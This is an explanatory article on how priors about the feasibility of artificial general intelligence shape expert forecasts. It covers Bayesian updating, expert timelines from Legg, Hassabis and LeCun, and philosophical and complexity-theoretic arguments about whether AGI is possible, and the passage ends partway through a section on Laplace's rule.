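# Priors about the feasibility of artificial general intelligence and how they shape expert forecasts

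## What a prior about feasibility is and how it changes a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Forecasts of its arrival range from "already here" to "never", even though forecasters have access to much the same evidence. They disagree partly because they interpret that evidence differently and partly because they started with different beliefs.

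A prior is the probability that a person assigns to a claim before taking a particular body of evidence into account. A feasibility prior is a prior on the claim that people can build AGI, either in principle, by current methods or within a stated period. It matters most to an unconditional forecast, which includes the chance that nobody ever builds AGI. A conditional forecast excludes that chance and covers only when AGI would arrive if it ever does. In both cases, the forecaster's timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates, though people often quote a single year from it.

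"Strong AI" is an older name for AGI, but in philosophy, since John Searle introduced the phrase in 1980, it has meant the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. People still mix the two senses. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* includes "systems possessing consciousness" in its list of proposed definitions of AGI, along with economically valuable work and the ability to learn new tasks. Someone can be sure that no program will ever be conscious and still expect programs to do all of an accountant's work by 2035, so we can't infer their forecast for AGI from the zero probability they give strong AI in Searle's sense.

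High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in surveys of researchers, means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than AGI. A system that matched a good radiologist but cost more to run would not meet it.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress keeps accelerating for a time. The idea is usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued for it in 1965. It is a separate claim from AGI, but it affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because anyone who expects the loop to start before AGI will expect the last part of the progress toward AGI to go quickly.

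### Which AGI?

Forecasters have to define AGI before they can estimate how likely it is, and even close colleagues define it differently. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), have both given dates for AGI.

Legg's scale starts at "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare feats such as devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI* describes his test for minimal AGI. The system would have to pass a broad suite of ordinary human tasks, and then teams of people with full access to it would have to search for months without finding a weak point.

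In the December 2025 interview behind that article, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. The episode summary for Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) places full AGI within a decade.

Hassabis sets a higher bar for AGI, which he defines as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His proposed Einstein Test would train a system only on what people knew by 1911, then check whether it could derive general relativity by itself. Most people, including most physicists, could not pass this test. In October 2026 he forecast AGI in two to three years, which Kanchwala converts to roughly 2028 or 2029 in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

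Hassabis has since changed that forecast. In April 2026 he thought AGI was very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five, give or take a year, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a report from the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻). Kanchwala cautions that other outlets cite different earlier figures, so exactly how his forecast changed is disputed.

Legg's and Hassabis's forecasts differ by a few years when compared on what looks like the same target, even though their headline dates for AGI are both around 2028. Legg's December 2025 figures put full AGI in the early 2030s, later than Hassabis's window, though Legg gave his figures ten months before Hassabis gave that window. Legg also attaches a probability to a deadline, while Hassabis gives a window without a probability.

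The dispute over the word continues. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He also granted that AGI remains a "gray, fuzzy thing". Siegler (2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*) quotes that remark with some mockery and thinks the term has become marketing.

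By the middle of that month, Legg had told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports his comment alongside the launch essay of the institute, which Legg and Hassabis direct with their colleague James Manyika. According to the essay, AGI requires all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and current systems still fail at some basic tasks. Brockman and Legg could agree on every fact about what Astra can do and still disagree about whether AGI has been achieved, so a prior about feasibility is meaningful only once the person who holds it has defined AGI.

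### Three questions in one

Even with the target fixed, "is AGI feasible?" runs together three questions.

AGI is possible in principle if no law of physics, logic or computation prevents it. Believing this doesn't commit a person to a date, so someone can be very confident that AGI is possible and expect it in the year 2500.

Current methods may be enough to reach artificial general intelligence if large neural networks, trained on data and refined by trial and error, get more computing power and ordinary improvements. Or the field may need an idea that nobody has had yet.

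Whether people can reach artificial general intelligence by a given date depends on money, chips, electricity and politics as well as on science. A treaty that banned large training runs would sharply lower the probability of reaching it by that date without changing whether it is possible in principle.

The three answers are only loosely connected. If AGI is impossible in principle, the other two answers are no. But current methods could be enough to reach AGI and still need forty more years of work. They could also fall short, and AGI might still arrive by 2035 because somebody finds the missing idea in 2030. Much argument about feasibility goes wrong because people are answering different questions. Someone who says AGI is possible, meaning that physics allows it, may not disagree with someone who says it isn't, meaning that language models won't get there.

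### The formula

For a fixed target, an unconditional forecast has two parts:

P(AGI by year t) = q × F(t)

Here q is the probability that anyone ever builds AGI, and F(t), which covers everything about timing, is the probability that AGI arrives by year t if anyone ever builds it. q cannot exceed the probability that AGI is possible in principle, because someone must also build it.

Two invented forecasters, Alma and Boris, have read the same papers and agree that if AGI ever comes, there is a 60% chance that it comes by 2050. So F(2050) = 0.6 for both. Alma takes it as given that someone will build AGI eventually, so her q is 1. Boris suspects that the project may fail and sets q at 0.3. Alma therefore puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 60%, and Boris puts it at 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%.

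From those two numbers it looks as though they disagree about the pace of progress. They don't disagree about pace at all.

Boris also has no median date, the year by which a forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, because his probability rises over time but can never pass 30%. The same is true of anyone whose q is below one half. If a questionnaire includes only the conditional question, Alma and Boris give identical answers, which is one reason some surveys have separate questions for "if" and "when".

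If 2050 passes without AGI, Boris's q drops from 30% to about 15%. His original beliefs can be represented as 100 equally likely futures. Nobody ever builds AGI in 70 of them, somebody builds it by 2050 in 18, and somebody builds it later in 12. Reaching 2051 without AGI rules out the 18, which leaves 82 futures, 12 of them with AGI. In general, the new q is q(1 − F) / (1 − qF), with F taken at the year that has just passed.

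All 100 of Alma's futures contain AGI. After 60 drop out, AGI still lies ahead in each of the remaining 40, so her q stays at 1.

The same uneventful year has pushed their forecasts further apart, though both did the arithmetic correctly. Suppose both had F(2075) = 0.8. In 2051 Alma gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2075 (20 of her 40 futures), while Boris gives about 7% (6 of his 82). Her forecast was a little over three times his before the deadline and is now nearly seven times his.

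Two forecasters can also publish the same number while holding different priors about feasibility. Carla, a third forecaster, thinks that AGI will almost certainly come but slowly, with q = 0.9 and F(2050) = 0.2. She reports 18%, the same as Boris. If 2050 passes without AGI, her q falls from 90% to about 88%, while Boris's falls by half. To tell them apart in advance, we would need to ask a second question, such as how likely AGI is ever to arrive.

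A single forecast sets a lower bound on q, because q × F(t) can't be larger than q. If Legg's 50% by 2028 is an unconditional forecast, then his q for minimal AGI is at least 0.5. The other 50% covers both "later" and "never", and we can't tell from this forecast alone how he would divide it.

Beliefs about current methods mostly affect F(t), and they can change a forecast a lot while q hardly changes. A forecaster might give a 40% chance that current methods will lead to AGI, a 50% chance that AGI will come but only through some new idea, and a 10% chance that it will never come. She gives AGI by 2040 a 90% chance if current methods work and a 20% chance if it takes a new idea. Her overall probability of AGI by 2040 is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 46%.

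Then she becomes convinced that current methods won't lead to AGI. Her q falls only from 90% to about 83%, but her forecast for 2040 falls from 46% to about 17%. A newspaper might well report that she had turned skeptical about AGI, even though she still thinks it will probably happen.

### How evidence moves a prior

The rule behind all these revisions is Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is 1 to 1 and 5% is 1 to 19. The rule is then:

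new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the evidence is if a claim is true as if it is false. Suppose the claim is "AGI is near" and the evidence is that an AI system completes a month-long research project without help. If that result is three times as likely when AGI is near as when it isn't, a forecaster who began at 5% moves from odds of 1:19 to 3:19, or about 14%. One who began at 50% moves from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. They agree on the strength of the evidence, so their forecasts differ only because their priors did.

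Evidence cannot change a prior of 0% or 100%. Odds of zero multiplied by three are still zero, and 100% corresponds to infinite odds, which no multiplication can change. The table extends the example to five independent results of the same strength, first in favor of the claim and then against it.

| Starting probability | After one result in favor | After five in favor | After five against |
|---|---|---|---|
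| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 14% | 93% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 75% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 99.7% | over 99.99% | 29% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Five results bring forecasters who started at 5% and 50% close together. With enough evidence that both interpret the same way, any prior other than 0% or 100% comes to matter little. But the results must be independent, because five benchmark records with a single cause, such as one larger training run, may be little more informative than one.

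Forecasters can also disagree about the ratio. Someone who thinks AI companies would be posting impressive results whether or not AGI was near will put the ratio close to 1 and barely change their forecast, whatever their prior. If two people still disagree widely after years of seeing the same evidence, the cause may be an extreme prior or different readings of that evidence.

### Certain and very likely

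In everyday speech, "AGI is certain" and "AGI is 99% likely" mean nearly the same thing, and they produce nearly the same forecast today. If F(2050) = 0.6, the probability of AGI by 2050 is 60% with q = 1 and 59.4% with q = 0.99.

The two forecasters diverge if AGI fails to arrive. Suppose both give a 99% chance that AGI arrives by 2100 if it ever does, and 2100 passes without it. The forecaster who started at q = 0.99 now has q at about 50%, because AGI's absence was certain if it was never going to happen, but had only a 1% chance if it was. The forecaster who started at q = 1 can only move the expected date later, because q = 1 is an assumption that no evidence can change.

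Cromwell's rule, a maxim in statistics, reserves probabilities of 0 and 1 for matters of logic. Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who begged the Church of Scotland in 1650 to consider that it might be mistaken. A forecaster might have an argument for setting the probability that AGI is possible in principle at 1, or very near it. A probability of 1 that someone will build it seems much harder to justify, because that depends on wars, laws and budgets as well as on science.

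A prior of q = 0 has the same defect, so a forecaster who holds it wouldn't change his mind even if AGI were built. If he saw a machine that did everything people can do, he would have to conclude that it wasn't really AGI, and AGI is defined so loosely that he could easily find a definition that excluded the machine.

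## Arguments that AGI is certain, possible or impossible

People who set q at 1 or 0 usually have an argument for it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) sort these and milder arguments into four positions. They call anyone who expects AI to transform society a "transformationalist" and anyone who doubts it a "skeptic", and split each camp into strong and weak. Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones think it is probable. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts of technology, but they fit different curves to the past and expect slower growth. Strong skeptics think either that nobody can usefully forecast technology so far ahead or that machines can't be intelligent.

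Fisher and Severini sort people by what they expect AI to do to society, but their categories translate well enough into feasibility priors. A strong transformationalist sets q at 1, and a weak one sets it high. A weak skeptic mostly disputes F(t), the timing. A strong skeptic who denies that machines can be intelligent sets q at 0, but one who distrusts long forecasts hasn't assigned a low probability to anything. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI's future effects to the next ten years, and it would be a mistake to record that as a forecast of no AGI by 2060.

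According to Fisher and Severini, three questions divide the camps:

- Can people develop a non-biological intelligence, and could they tell if they had succeeded?
- Over what span of time can anyone reasonably predict technology?
- Will innovation speed up, hold steady or stagnate?

They describe the last question as a race between innovations and the bottlenecks they must overcome. Progress stagnates if bottlenecks multiply faster than innovations, and accelerates without an obvious end if innovations multiply faster.

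Fisher and Severini also think that none of these questions is open to scientific proof, and that experts who disagree about AI's future are therefore really disagreeing about philosophy and history. That is at least plausible for the question about non-biological intelligence, but it seems too strong for the question about growth. Their main evidence for stagnation is a 2020 estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and a measurement like that can change a forecast even though it can't prove what will happen next.

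### Inevitable or only likely

In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge became the first to claim in print that a technological "singularity" was inevitable. People use the word loosely, but it mainly means an intelligence explosion that leaves human abilities far behind. Vinge was more certain that it would happen than how, which he called "not important". In a 1993 paper for NASA, he named three causes: accelerating technological progress, an intelligence explosion, and competition to get there first. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030.

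Competition is a good reason to expect that people will try to build AGI, but it doesn't show that they can. Alchemists had strong incentives to turn lead into gold, but their methods failed despite centuries of trying.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to show that continued progress is guaranteed. He grants that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. But he argues that a new technology always takes over and improves even faster, so the whole series keeps growing exponentially. He calls this the Law of Accelerating Returns and traces it back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. Extrapolating from this trend, he predicts that the singularity, which he calls our "destiny", will arrive in the mid-2040s.

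Fisher and Severini cite an older forecast that should worry anyone who extrapolates from hardware trends to machine intelligence. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams took the doubling rate of coal extraction, extended it to technology and then to thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Coal extraction was a poor guide to progress in thought, and although transistor counts may be a better one, they still measure hardware rather than intelligence.

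The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects much the same future as Vinge and Kurzweil but doesn't call it inevitable. In 2009 he said it depends on present trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thought likely but not guaranteed. His position is easier to defend than theirs, because the reasons Vinge and Kurzweil give for expecting a trend to continue can make that outcome very probable but not certain.

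Kurzweil's most persistent critic is Theodore Modis, whose early research supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Modis thinks that anything subject to competition eventually reaches a limit, and that Kurzweil has therefore mistaken the middle of one big S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off.

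The mathematics shows why neither man could settle this from the data. The usual S-curve, the logistic, is

x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate and t₀ is the date at which growth reaches half the ceiling. Long before t₀, the formula gives almost the same values as the plain exponential K·e^(r(t − t₀)). When x stands at 1% of its ceiling, the exponential is only about 1% too high. At 10% of the ceiling it is 11% too high, which noisy data can easily hide, and at half the ceiling it is twice the true value. So early data can reveal the growth rate quite well and say almost nothing about the ceiling.

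Modis ran into this problem himself when he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption in 2005 and expected the number of users to stabilize at around 72%. About 92% of people in the United States now use the internet, and the share is still rising. Modis had described his figure as notional, so we shouldn't make too much of the miss. Still, internet adoption was a favorable case for his method because a share of a population can't exceed 100%, whereas nobody knows where the ceiling on machine ability is.

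Whether progress follows an exponential or an S-curve matters less for AGI than the dispute suggests, because an S-curve that levels off well above human ability produces AGI just as surely as an exponential does. Growth only has to last long enough to reach AGI, so Fisher and Severini ask for too much when they write that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must argue that technology will keep progressing exponentially.

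### The brain as an existence proof

The usual argument that AGI is possible in principle is that human brains are physical objects and have general intelligence, so no law of physics forbids a physical object from having it. This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that people could build AGI, since they can't necessarily make everything that nature can.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher of mind David Chalmers offers two arguments to close the gap. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. His conclusions hold "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing such as a war, a ban or a loss of interest stops people from using the abilities they have.

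The emulation argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully, as the parts of a heart or a liver do. Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behavior. He expects us to become able to do this because he thinks we can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, and because brain science keeps advancing with no limit in sight. If we judge intelligence by behavior, such an emulation would be AI almost by definition.

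Some critics reject the claim about microphysics. They have a point if the goal is to predict exactly what a particular person will think next, since tiny errors in a simulated brain could grow until its thoughts diverged from that person's. But an emulation only has to behave as some brain might, not match a particular one.

A stronger objection concerns the word "capacity". A simulation can be possible in principle and still need more computing power, or finer brain scans, than anyone will ever pay for. Chalmers allows centuries, which weakens this objection, but he doesn't calculate what emulation would cost.

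A dualist might also deny that the brain is a machine, holding that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain in ways that no device could copy. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this version of it. He doesn't call the matter entirely settled, though, so he doesn't treat the conclusion of his own argument as certain.

His evolutionary argument is shorter:

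1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution got there with no foresight at all. People have foresight, so they ought to be able to get there faster.

An obvious objection is that evolution might have needed extraordinary luck, or a history too long and complex to repeat. Chalmers responds by rewording the premises to specify that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise easier to accept but moves the doubt about luck to the first. The doubt remains because only creatures on a planet where evolution succeeded can ask how hard it was, so our own existence is weak evidence about the odds.

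After hearing Chalmers give a talk on the subject, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained in a commentary carried by the IEET, a think tank, that Chalmers refused to define his terms. Chalmers does define them in the published article, where he also admits that intelligence may not be a single quantity and suggests using particular abilities, such as programming, instead.

These arguments give strong support to the claim that AGI is possible in principle, weaker support to the claim that people will build it within a few centuries, and almost none to a forecast of any particular decade. Chalmers himself wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He thought that the main obstacle was software and that the long run of failed predictions in AI should make people revise their priors significantly.

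### What the impossibility arguments would rule out

An argument that AGI is impossible is useful to a forecaster only if it identifies something that no AI will ever do. Several of the best-known arguments rule out very little.

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is the clearest example. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook written in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes in the book and passes out the ones it prescribes. To those outside, the answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argues that the man understands none of it, and that a computer running a program doesn't understand either, because it too only manipulates symbols by their shapes.

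Forecasts of AGI don't depend on whether the whole room understands Chinese even if the man doesn't, which philosophers still dispute. Searle stipulates that the room's answers are perfect, so his argument bears only on understanding and rules out no behavior. Chalmers likewise sets this objection aside, arguing that a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it had a mind.

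Hubert Dreyfus's main critique, published in 1972, concerned how machines could behave. He argued that skilled people don't follow rules. A driver or a nurse sees at once what matters in a situation, and no list of explicit rules could capture that, because each rule would need further rules about when it applies. If he was right, a program made of hand-written rules will never handle ordinary life. His argument has held up well against the programs he was attacking. But Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be another kind of mechanical system, such as a network of simple units that learns, which is how today's AI systems are built.

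The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in his 1994 book used a theorem of Kurt Gödel's to argue that no machine can equal a human mind. Gödel had proved that any consistent formal system able to do basic arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. For a system F, this sentence, G, means roughly "F does not prove G". Lucas reasoned that if a mathematician's mind were a machine, its output would match some formal system F. F could not prove G, but the mathematician can see that G is true. Lucas concluded that the mathematician isn't F, and that the same goes for any other formal system.

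The problem is the step where the mathematician sees that G is true. G is guaranteed to be true only if F is consistent, so she would have to know that her own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. People don't know that about themselves, and many careful thinkers have found contradictions in their own beliefs. She can safely say only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and a machine can prove that too.

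If the argument worked, it would rule out a computer program with the full mathematical insight of a human, but not AGI. Penrose thinks the brain exploits quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but, as Chalmers points out, an artificial device could exploit them too. So Penrose's view would change what engineers have to build, and probably how long they take, without making q zero.

*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, is a recent and more ambitious attempt. One reviewer, the AI researcher Walid Saba, called it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that would run on a computer. They conclude that no computer will equal human intelligence.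 Language is one of their main cases, so their argument implies that machines will fail at open-ended conversation in particular.

Even if nobody will ever have an exact model of the brain, this would rule out intelligent machines only if building one required such a model. That premise needs defending. Engineers built airplanes without a model of a bird. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, although their developers had no mathematical theory of a human speaker to put into them. Anyone who thinks these conversations fall short has to say where, and the objection is then a claim about performance that people can test.

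### A proof about learning from human behavior

The most precise argument that AGI is infeasible is a theorem in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that human thought is a kind of computation, so AGI is possible in principle, but they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's line that "Flying pigs are also possible in principle". They deny that anyone can build AGI in practice by machine learning.

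They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with every advantage. She has perfect data about what people do in different situations, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves roughly as people do. The standard is very low:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

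Here s is a situation drawn from the data, B is the set of all possible behaviors, and B_s is the set of behaviors a person might show in s. If 5 behaviors out of 100 would be humanlike, a random guess succeeds 5% of the time, and A must beat 5% by some margin ε(n) that doesn't shrink too fast as n, the complexity of the situations, grows. Dr. Ingenia only needs a non-negligible chance of succeeding.

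Van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning intractable, which means that the time and data it takes grow explosively with n, so that no realistic amount of either is enough beyond small cases. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Take a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It consists of strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin flip. The task is to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara had already proved this intractable.
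2. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
3. Give M the labeled strings, treating each string as a "situation" and its label as the "behavior".
4. Run M many times and test the programs it produces on fresh samples. If the best one beats chance, a perfect predictor must exist. If none does, there is none.
5. So M would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. Therefore no such M exists.

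From this they conclude that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even a coherent part of one. They call such systems "decoys", however impressive the systems look. In 2026 van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the third step. Dr. Ingenia's method only needs to work on human behavior, but the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, whether or not it has any connection to human behavior. A method could learn human behavior very well and still be useless on those strings, so the contradiction does not follow.

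Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that M has to work on every such distribution, as their appendix requires. Guerzhoy notes that in that case they have proved only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input, are one example.

He supports this with a reductio. Every step of the proof still works if "human behavior" is replaced with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. The same is true for telling bright images from dark ones. The proof would therefore make even that task intractable to learn, so it must contain an error.

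The argument doesn't account for the structure in the data. Human behavior is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. A learning method with suitable built-in tendencies can exploit this structure, as image networks do with photographs. Whether anyone will find the right tendencies for general intelligence is an open question, and Guerzhoy notes that he hasn't proved AGI to be possible.

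His reply looks deci­sive for the purposes of forecasting: the theorem gives no reason to lower q.

 

Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem also concerns whether a system would behave as people do, mistakes included, whereas most forecasters define AGI as matching people at tasks. A system could do that using very different methods, as a calculator does when it divides. So even a repaired proof might rule out a convincing imitation of a person but not a machine that can do the person's job.

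### Possible, but not by scaling language models

Neither Yann LeCun nor Gary Marcus thinks that human-level AI is impossible, though the press often presents them as AGI skeptics. They doubt one method of reaching it, which is to keep making large language models (LLMs) larger. In a forecast, this view shifts F(t) toward later dates and leaves q high. Most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence also doubted that scaling current approaches would produce AGI.

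LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his part in developing neural networks, left Meta to found AMI Labs, which had raised over $1 billion by April 2026. That month Brown University (2026) reported a lecture in which he described hundreds of billions of dollars of investment as a bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence and said, "It's complete BS." In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he also objects to the term AGI, arguing that human intelligence is itself "quite specialized".

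LeCun's main argument compares the amount of data that models and children take in. He repeated it in November 2026, according to *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, each roughly a word. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, for a total of about 115 terabytes. By this estimate, a four-year-old has taken in as much data through the eyes as the biggest models get from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

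The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that the two amounts of data are similar, which doesn't mean that text is insufficient. Children who are blind from birth get none of the visual data and still become generally intelligent, so general intelligence can't depend on it. They do touch things and move around, so LeCun may still be right that a mind needs contact with the physical world. The argument also covers only training on text, while AI companies also train their models on images and by trial and error.

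LeCun's better evidence is what machines still can't do. According to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he pointed out in Seoul in October 2026 that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere. He accepts that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but says most of the real world isn't that predictable.

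LeCun wants to build "world models" instead, which predict what will happen after an action so that a system can plan. His design, called JEPA, learns an abstract summary of a scene and predicts the next summary rather than every pixel of the video, leaving out details that nobody could foresee. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports him saying that AMI's models can already flag physically impossible events in video. That result is promising but a long way from human-level intelligence.

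Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks need help from symbolic systems, which manipulate explicit rules. He complains that LLMs are unreliable. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) grants that there is a case that LLMs are improving, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions that companies are investing. This argument is mainly about money, but it bears on AGI indirectly, because if investors lose patience, every approach, including his own, will have less computing power.

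It is getting harder to say what would prove LeCun or Marcus right. If an LLM that also trains on video and uses symbolic software reaches AGI in 2030, both could say that scaling alone had failed, and their opponents could say that LLMs had succeeded. A forecaster who gives a probability that "current methods" will be enough should first say which additions would still count as current.

### What the mathematical results of 2026 count against

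In 2026 AI systems began to settle famous open problems in mathematics. On October 6 OpenAI released 372 papers of new results from an internal model. One gives an algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic operation in signal processing, that takes very slightly fewer than the usual n log n steps. In November Levent Alpoge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

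The argument from Gödel's theorem is the impossibility argument most vulnerable to these results. They don't refute it, because Lucas and Penrose were talking about sentences that a given formal system can't prove, and any computer-checked proof is carried out within a formal system. But the argument mattered to forecasters because it seemed to show that real mathematical discovery needs something no computer has. OpenAI's model has now produced hundreds of papers of new results, so finding proofs of that kind doesn't depend on any special insight that only people have.

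The results also make "decoy" a strange word for these systems, if it means something that only looks capable. Van Rooij and colleagues can still argue that the models don't think as people do, and they may well be right. The results barely affect LeCun's position, since he lists mathematics among the things LLMs do well, although he said so in Seoul six days after OpenAI's release.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks many skeptics should revise their views more than they have. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues said they would take the idea of AI takeover seriously if AI solved major mathematical problems, perhaps even the Clay Millennium Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. He has no patience with people who now say that of course AI can do this and set a new test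 instead.

In terms of Bayes' rule, those colleagues had committed in advance to a high likelihood ratio for this evidence, so they can't call it weak just because they have now seen it.

They can say that they were mistaken about the ratio, but they need a reason. Chess provides a precedent. People once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world champion, but in 1997 a machine did it with fast search and no general intelligence. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, suggests how the same could be true of mathematics. He writes that the new system might be a real step toward AGI or a clever use of synthetic data and Lean, a program that checks proofs, "with no generality whatsoever". He complains that OpenAI disclosed too little about its procedure and failure rate for anyone to tell which.

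Mathematics is unusual because proofs can be checked quickly, with little compute and without error, so a model can try a million proofs and keep the one that passes. No such check exists for raising a child, running a company or deciding whether a novel is any good. Acemoglu is most doubtful about AI in this kind of work. Where nobody can specify the desired outcome, a model has to learn from what people do, and he expects it to do no better than they do. A model's proofs are not evidence against his view of such work or against LeCun's point about the physical world, and they have no bearing on whether Claude understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

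Proving theorems is only part of mathematics. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." By that standard, much of the work on the 372 papers remains. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of them, though he has no doubt that useful things will follow if mathematicians come to understand the ideas. He adds that people could also leave understanding and applying the ideas to AI.

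Marcus's two possibilities lead to different predictions. If the methods behind the proofs are general, the same models should soon get much better at work that no program can check, such as managing a long project or diagnosing a patient with an odd combination of symptoms. If the methods depend on Lean, the gains should stay mostly in mathematics and code. The proofs aren't evidence for one possibility over the other, because both predict success in mathematics.

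## Calculating a prior from years of failure and lists of requirements

By the end of 2020, people had been trying to build AGI for 64 years without success. How much that should lower a forecast depends on how hard AGI looked before anyone started. Davidson (2021) turns this idea into a calculation in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI risk research now called Coefficient Giving.

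Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that most people count as the start of AI research. Once a year she hears how many researchers work on AI, how much computing power they use and whether anyone has built AGI, but nothing else about what the machines can do. Davidson asks what probability she should give, in 2021, to AGI by the end of 2036.

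Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. The isolated woman's answer is only a starting point, and anyone who has followed the field should adjust it. Working it out is still useful because it shows how much each belief changes a forecast.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure we could be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we knew only that it had risen on each of the last N days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, p, and assumed that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. After N sunrises in N days, the chance of another is (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the fraction of days with a sunrise if we add two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

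For AGI, every year so far is a failed trial. After 64 failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/66, and the chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80

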